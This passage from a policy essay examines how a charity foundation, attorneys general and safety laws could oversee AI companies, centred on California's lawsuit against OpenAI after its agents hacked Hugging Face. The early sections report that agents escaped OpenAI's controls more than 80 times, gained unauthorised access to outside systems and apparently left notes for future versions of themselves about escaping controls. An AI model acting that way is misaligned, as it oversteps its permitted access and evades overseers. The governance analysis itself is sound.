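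Afterwards, the company paused some work on Astra, a then unreleased model that was approaching what the framework defines as a critical level of hacking ability. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and an updated framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. It is not publicly known whether the SSC asked for the pause or approved the restart. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

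### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general reacted quickly, sending OpenAI a letter on 4 August that told it to preserve every record of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They wanted any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls. Such a letter does not force a company to hand anything over, but it makes destroying evidence much riskier.

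Bonta's office said in early September that it was investigating. Later that month OpenAI disclosed several more safety incidents. Around the beginning of October Bonta issued a subpoena, which CBS News covered in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

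Bonta accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and withholding details of the incidents it knew about, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). He said it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The MOU already entitled his office to meet senior company staff every quarter, but if his account is right, those meetings were a poor substitute for documents.

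OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure alone doesn't show how serious most of those incidents were.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is not known to have sued OpenAI or announced an investigation of her own. OpenAI promised her regular meetings, so she could be pressing the foundation in private.

### The laws California used

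Bonta filed his lawsuit on 16 November in the Superior Court in San Francisco, the same court that the MOU names for disputes between him and the foundation. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers a large number of people. The page does not cite charity law or the MOU.

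The Unfair Competition Law lets Bonta challenge what OpenAI told the public. He alleges that it promised strict controls and constant oversight during testing but removed safeguards from its experimental models and broke its own policies. The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, and Bonta argues that businesses, governments and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

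California's attorney general is asking for an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove the danger). Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that the state wanted damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties, which punish a defendant rather than compensate its victims.

The penalties would depend on how a court counts violations, since the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. OpenAI would hardly notice the smaller sum, and an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more.

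The foundation is also a defendant. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta refers to the foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and calls them "a leading artificial intelligence business", treating the charity as part of the business that caused the danger rather than as an overseer that failed to prevent it. If a court made the foundation pay part of the penalties, the money would come from the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

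Florida had taken a similar approach on 1 June, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit relied on consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). His office also named the foundation as a defendant. Uthmeier had fewer options than Bonta because Florida has no agreement with the foundation and is not one of the two states that oversaw its restructuring.

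OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. Not For Private Gain gives his point about the other laboratories some support. It notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

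That reply would be much weaker against a claim under charity law. OpenAI's controlling charity had made specific safety promises to Bonta, and it could not excuse breaking them by pointing to competitors that had made no such promises.

### Why Bonta may have left charity law aside

When the restructuring went ahead, Bonta said he had obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Just over a year later, he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The conduct he described is very close to what the mission-only rule was meant to prevent.

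Bonta has not publicly explained his choice of laws, but the claims he brought have practical advantages over a charity case:

| | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Charity law and the MOU |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | Misleading, unfair or unlawful business conduct, or a danger to many people | A breach of the directors' duties or of a promise in the MOU |
| Whose conduct matters most | The company's, including its employees' | The foundation's and its directors' |
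| What a court could order | Safer testing, removal of the danger, civil penalties | Compliance with the MOU, removal of foundation directors, repayment of losses |

A case about testing can rely on technical records and OpenAI's public statements. But to win a charity case, Bonta would probably need to show what the foundation's directors knew, what they asked and why they failed to act. He might find little evidence either way, because the SSC does not have to keep a written record of its reasons.

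The facts Bonta alleges could still support a charity case later, for example if company directors had approved faster testing to please investors and the foundation had kept them on. But he describes the problem as an "internal culture" that favours growth, which is harder to attribute to a particular director. He reserved all his rights in the MOU, so he could bring a charity claim directly, or he could use the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state treat a breach of another law, such as charity law, as an unlawful business practice.

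Bonta had charity law and a signed agreement that covered safety, but he chose laws he could have used against a company with no foundation. By contrast, Pennsylvania's attorney general stretched charity law in 2002 to protect Hershey's factory jobs.

### Staff and directors

The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Under the MOU, it could have asked the company for more staff. The agreement on the company's support is not public, so company employees may have helped the committee without outsiders knowing.

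The foundation's philanthropy is easier to see. The OpenAI Foundation's home page lists three priority programmes, which include curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of that $167 billion. Spending more on grants would not make up for weak oversight of the company. But a small oversight staff would cost very little compared with these sums, so a lack of money can't explain why the foundation doesn't have one.

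Paul Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about seven weeks before the MOU's deadline for a second foundation-only director. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was partly a public relations move after the incident. But Christiano's background in AI safety lets him question the company's technical claims in a way few charity directors could.

He did not change the board's balance much. In July the foundation had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run financial companies and sit on both boards. The share of independent directors on the foundation's board rose from one in eight (12.5%) in October 2025 to two in eleven (about 18%). Vélez's and Vince's companies are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest.

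### Twenty commitments after ten months

Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with twenty commitments in its agreements with California and Delaware:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation keeps its power over directors; SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's contractual approval right; regular meetings with the attorneys general |
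| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the foundation; majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent committees and conflict-of-interest policies |
| Too early to judge | 2 | Another foundation-only director; annual mission report |

The campaign is one of OpenAI's best-informed critics, and even after the Hugging Face incident it did not identify a definite breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for that. But "presumed compliant" mostly means that the campaign saw no sign of a problem and could not check. It could confirm compliance with only five of the twenty commitments, plus a sixth after Christiano's appointment. Bonta and Jennings can find out more than the public, though Bonta's complaint about the subpoenas suggests that even he has had trouble doing so.

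The annual report on the company's progress towards its mission was supposed to help with this. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain wanted OpenAI to explain in it what role the SSC had played in the incident, when the committee had delayed models, and what staff it had. OpenAI could leave out all of these details and still comply with the MOU.

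On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments address the failures behind the incident more directly than a mission report would. But they are voluntary, like most of the reforms OpenAI has proposed for itself, and the MOU does not oblige the company to continue them.

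Critics have also alleged self-dealing, which charity regulators usually pursue. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the MOU, while Altman, Brockman and a board member, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras. Altman reportedly had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The *Report Card* calls this pattern self-dealing, but the shareholdings alone don't prove it, because such a contract can be proper if directors with no stake in it approve fair terms. A US House committee has opened an investigation. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares, but that review would mainly protect investors rather than the charity.

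## Could a foundation regulator make a controlling AI foundation enforce safety?

A foundation regulator could probably make a board consider a safety warning, but it would be much less likely to stop a dangerous release in time. In the United States it would have to persuade a judge. In Denmark and Germany it could give the foundation orders without a judge's approval, but those orders would not bind the company. In a structure like Bosch's, no foundation regulator could act.

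### Six conditions

A regulator could make a controlling foundation enforce safety only if all of these were true:

- Safety is part of the foundation's purpose. Otherwise, ignoring a danger to the public may breach the board's duties only if it also costs the charity money.
- The foundation has the power to stop the company, through its votes, a right to replace directors or a veto.
- The regulator learns of the danger while there is still time to act.
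- The regulator can judge how serious the danger is, or can hire people who can.
- A court or the regulator can make an order that would prevent the harm, not just punish it.
- Officials are willing to use their powers against a large and popular company.

This test is hard to meet. For example, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26% of the time.

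OpenAI's foundation does fairly well on both purpose and power. It can replace the company's directors at any time, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule the company's decisions to release models. Company policy leaves those decisions to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

A regulator's greatest weakness would be its lack of information. The memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California does not require OpenAI to notify the attorney general before it releases a model. The public learned of the SSC's two formal delays only because its chair testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Officials' willingness to intervene also depends on politics. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general had voters in Hershey to consider, but few voters would notice if a foundation's board failed to read a test report.

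### A warning that the board ignores

Suppose a foundation controls an AI company, and the foundation's charter commits it to the safe development of AI. The company plans to release a model in 14 days. Its head of testing sends test results to the foundation's board, showing that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon and that its safeguards often fail. The company's managers dispute the results. The board does not reply, meet or ask for more information, so the head of testing sends the same results to the foundation's regulator.

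The regulator could try to stop the release, replace the board, or make the board consider the warning. These actions require very different amounts of proof and time.

The attorney general of California or Delaware could write to the board the same day. If the board did not answer, the attorney general could ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or two, and then for an injunction lasting until trial. Pennsylvania's attorney general got an injunction against Hershey's trustees 12 days after asking for it. An injunction that fast would come just in time here.

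To get an order requiring the board to consider the warning, the attorney general would mainly have to prove that the board had received it and done nothing. An email delivering the warning and a lack of minutes showing any discussion of it might be enough. Delaware law governs the duties of foundations chartered there, including OpenAI's, and Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly ignore a serious warning as disloyal, not just careless. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors, who had set up no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. A foundation's directors are further removed from the product, but that would be a weak defense if they had received the test results directly.

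Replacing the board would take far longer than 14 days. In California, a judge would first have to decide whether the state's rule on removing nonprofit directors applied to a foundation chartered in Delaware. Delaware's rule is narrower and generally requires an earlier conviction or a judgment that the director was disloyal.

The attorney general could most easily get an order stopping the release by asking only for a pause until the board had met and recorded a decision. A pause would keep things as they were, which is what temporary orders usually aim to do. The attorney general would also have to name the company as a defendant, because it is releasing the model. At OpenAI, the attorney general could cite the company's contract giving the SSC an approval right. The company might reply that an order against releasing a model restrains its freedom of speech, and the law on that is unsettled.

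The attorney general would have a much weaker case once the board had met. If its members heard from both sides and approved the release for reasons connected to the mission, the attorney general would have to show that no loyal and careful board could have approved it. The judge would then face a dispute between experts about biology and software safeguards, and would probably defer to the board.

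**Denmark.** The Danish Business Authority could demand the board's correspondence and minutes, and fine its members for each day they delayed. It could then order the board, without going to court, to correct a breach of the charter. It would normally have to hear the board's side first, but could set a short deadline for the response in an emergency. The 2026 amendment would help because it expressly requires boards to realise the purposes in their charters.

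The authority could also remove unsuitable board members, though ignoring one warning might not prove a member unsuitable. Even a completely new foundation board would need time to change the company's course. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needed 24 days to replace Novo Nordisk's directors after the company announced their departure, because a listed company has to call a shareholders' meeting. The foundation could have moved faster if it had owned the whole company.

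The authority has no power to stop the release itself. Even if the release might ruin the foundation, the rule on consent doesn't apply, because it covers only decisions that the foundation's board carries out or takes part in, and this board has done nothing.

If the AI company were controlled by a true foundation in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the authority could order the board to consider the warning by a set deadline. It would have to show that ignoring the warning broke the law or the charter, or disregarded the founder's intent. The legal protection for reasonable, informed decisions would not help the board members, because they made no such decision. The authority could also suspend them while it investigated. A court challenge normally puts such an order on hold, unless the authority gives written reasons why it must take effect immediately.

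German law also comes closest to letting a foundation regulator stop a release. If a foundation's board misses its deadline, the authority can act in its place. The owners of a GmbH, a limited liability company, can give its managers binding instructions. So if the foundation owned an AI company organized as a GmbH, the authority could in theory use the foundation's rights to instruct the managers to delay the release. This would not work in a stock company such as Zeiss, whose executives run the business on their own responsibility.

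No German authority is known to have used its power in this way. To do so, an authority would have to show that the charter left the board no other lawful choice, which would be difficult while the company's experts disagreed. It could not give the order if the charter provided for an independent control body.

In a structure like Bosch's, the charity's board has no voting power to stop the release. The partners who hold the votes could probably stop it, but no foundation authority could force them to.

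The table compares the options, with rough estimates of the time each would take.

| Setting | Make the board consider the warning | Replace the board | Stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California or Delaware | Court order within days, on proof that the board ignored the warning | Court case lasting months or years, on proof of a serious breach | Short pause within days; a lasting ban would need proof that no loyal board could approve the release |
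| Denmark | Authority's own order within days, on proof of a breach | Authority's own decision, probably within weeks, on proof of unsuitability | No power over the company |
| Germany, true foundation | Authority's own order within days, on proof of a breach | Suspension within days, removal later, for an important reason | Possible in theory if the company is a GmbH and the charter leaves no other choice |
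| Germany, structure like Bosch's | No foundation regulator | No foundation regulator | No foundation regulator |

### Anthropic's trust has no public supervisor

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also gave an independent body power over its board. That body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A purpose trust serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Anthropic's trust is not a charity that an attorney general routinely supervises.

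According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing that November, the trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but gives it no right to profits. In practice, that majority is four of seven seats. The company's seven founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The founders' share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

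The trust can lose its majority in practice if one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would give them a chance to object through the directors they elect. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen a rule in the prospectus explicitly requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

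The directors also have a less demanding duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit even in safety decisions, where OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

If Anthropic's trustees received the warning in the hypothetical and ignored it, the public would have little recourse. Only the company and qualifying groups of shareholders can enforce the trust, according to a 2023 legal account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Both could lose money from a delay, so neither has an obvious reason to make the trustees stricter about safety. Delaware's attorney general might argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable, but no such claim is publicly known.

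A large enough majority of shareholders can also amend the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and says it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this description. In October the four trustees were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. They have experience of serious risks, but none is known mainly for research on AI safety.

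Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that becoming a public benefit corporation does not by itself make directors accountable to the public, which is the problem the trust was supposed to solve. Outsiders can at least examine the trust more closely now that Anthropic has filed the previously private trust agreement with its listing documents, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

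The listing also made one kind of lawsuit easier. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to balance. In a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue, which would have been worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A pension fund or a charity worried about safety could afford that, but the directors would win if their decision was informed, disinterested and one a sensible person could support.

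### The case for charity supervision

Charity law can cover risks that legislators have not thought of. A safety statute usually names the tests a company must run or the harms it must prevent, while a foundation with a broad safety purpose must respond to a new danger as soon as it learns of one. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even if it meets every standard the company has adopted.

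A regulator can also supervise effectively without settling the technical question. In the hypothetical, the attorney general only had to show that the board had never asked about it. A board that expects to explain its decisions will be more careful, and one that has met and heard the evidence may well decide to delay.

An attorney general can also hold individuals responsible. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay most fines without changing its behaviour, but its directors will not want a judge to find them disloyal. A regulator can also bargain for new duties when a charity needs its cooperation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did this with OpenAI in 2025, long before legislators could have agreed on the same terms.

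Finally, a foundation can oversee everything the company does, including how it trains models and uses them internally, whereas product laws tend to focus on what the company sells.

### The case for safety, consumer and nuisance law

The most obvious weakness of charity supervision is that charities don't control most AI companies. Google and Meta have no foundation above them, and Anthropic's trust has no public supervisor. If charity law made OpenAI delay a model by three months, a competitor could release an equally dangerous one in the meantime. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that AI companies of every legal form resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. The SSC's delays suggest that this is too sweeping, but if legal form matters as little as Lévesque thinks, rules that apply to all AI companies make more sense than charity supervision.

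Safety laws also bind the company directly, so a regulator enforcing one does not need a court to order the foundation to pressure the board that appoints the managers. The regulator can also collect information routinely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects certain employees, such as the head of testing in the hypothetical, who report catastrophic risks.

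SB 53 has serious limits of its own. It does not give the state a general power to approve or block releases, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in June 2026. Companies also write the frameworks that the law makes them follow, so they have a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the company's main safety policy. The new framework applies largely to models that OpenAI has released to others, and it leaves out the main policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

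European law comes closer to providing the power needed in this hypothetical. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk from a powerful general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power covers models on the EU market whatever the developer's legal form, so it would apply equally to a foundation-controlled company in Denmark, one controlled by a true German foundation, and one with Bosch's structure. But the Commission would still need to learn of the danger early, and a recall can't undo the release of a model that people can download and copy.

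Consumer and nuisance law are available in the United States now, and California chose them for its lawsuit against OpenAI. If a company falsely claimed to have tested a model thoroughly, the attorney general could ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Because that law expressly allows injunctions, California courts would presume that the harm to the public outweighed the harm to the defendant once the state showed that it would probably win. The attorney general could not always count on that presumption in a charity case. But a company could avoid much of the risk under consumer law by promising less. Nuisance law does not depend on promises, but it is easier to use after something has gone wrong.

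A safety law with a power of recall is clearly better than charity law for stopping a particular release. Charity law is more useful when the danger is new, the company has met its other legal obligations, and nobody in charge has thought about the problem. An attorney general could use the same test results to support both a consumer claim against the company and a charity claim against the foundation's board.

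### Reforms that would help

**Independent directors.** Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If all nine stayed on both boards, the foundation would need eight more independent directors for an independent majority. It would be simpler for some of the nine to leave one of the boards. The foundation's board would lose some knowledge of the business, but its two independent directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, already attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

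Staff might make more difference than part-time directors, who can't check hundreds of pages of test results before each release. Hiring 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost the foundation $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. They should work for the foundation and report to the SSC, since employees on loan from the company would have to criticise the people who decide their careers.

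*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes changing corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. This would cover companies without a foundation, but creating a committee is easier than making it effective. OpenAI has one, and Anthropic had a safety and risk committee with two members in October 2026, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A law would help more if it also gave the committee independent staff and required it to review each major model and record its reasons.

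Giving more people standing to sue would make the public less dependent on one elected official. But a broad right to sue would also attract competitors and campaigners who want to delay a product for their own reasons. Legislators could limit this risk by letting outsiders seek only an order requiring the board to consider a documented warning. California already has a narrower option, because its attorney general can authorise someone else to sue a nonprofit's directors in the state's interest. The office could authorise a public-interest group with technical expertise.

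A **court-appointed monitor** is an outside expert who checks for a court whether an organisation is complying with an order or settlement. A monitor would address the regulator's lack of information and expertise, because they could read test results as they arrived, attend SSC meetings and warn the attorney general within hours. The foundation or company would pay for this. But a court would normally appoint a monitor only after a judgment or settlement, so the monitor could not help with the first dangerous release. A monitor could also become too close to the company after working alongside its staff for years.

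OpenAI has already invited outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use the state's lawsuit to seek a settlement that makes these assessments compulsory and requires the assessors to report to his office as well.

OpenAI discloses so little about its oversight that outsiders can struggle to learn even whether an investigation exists. According to Bracy, California's attorney general had confirmed one to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition by July 2026, in response to a public records request. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to say in its annual report how it told the SSC about safety incidents and whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. These details would help outsiders judge whether the foundation is doing its job, but an annual report would come too late to stop an imminent release.

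A confidential notice before each major release would be more useful for that. The SSC could send both attorneys general a short record of the warnings it had received, the evidence it had considered and its reasons for approving the model. OpenAI could later publish a version without the details that might help an attacker. The record would take little work to produce, and failing to send it would be a clear breach, which an attorney general could take to a judge before the release. California could add this requirement by amending the MOU, if the foundation agreed.
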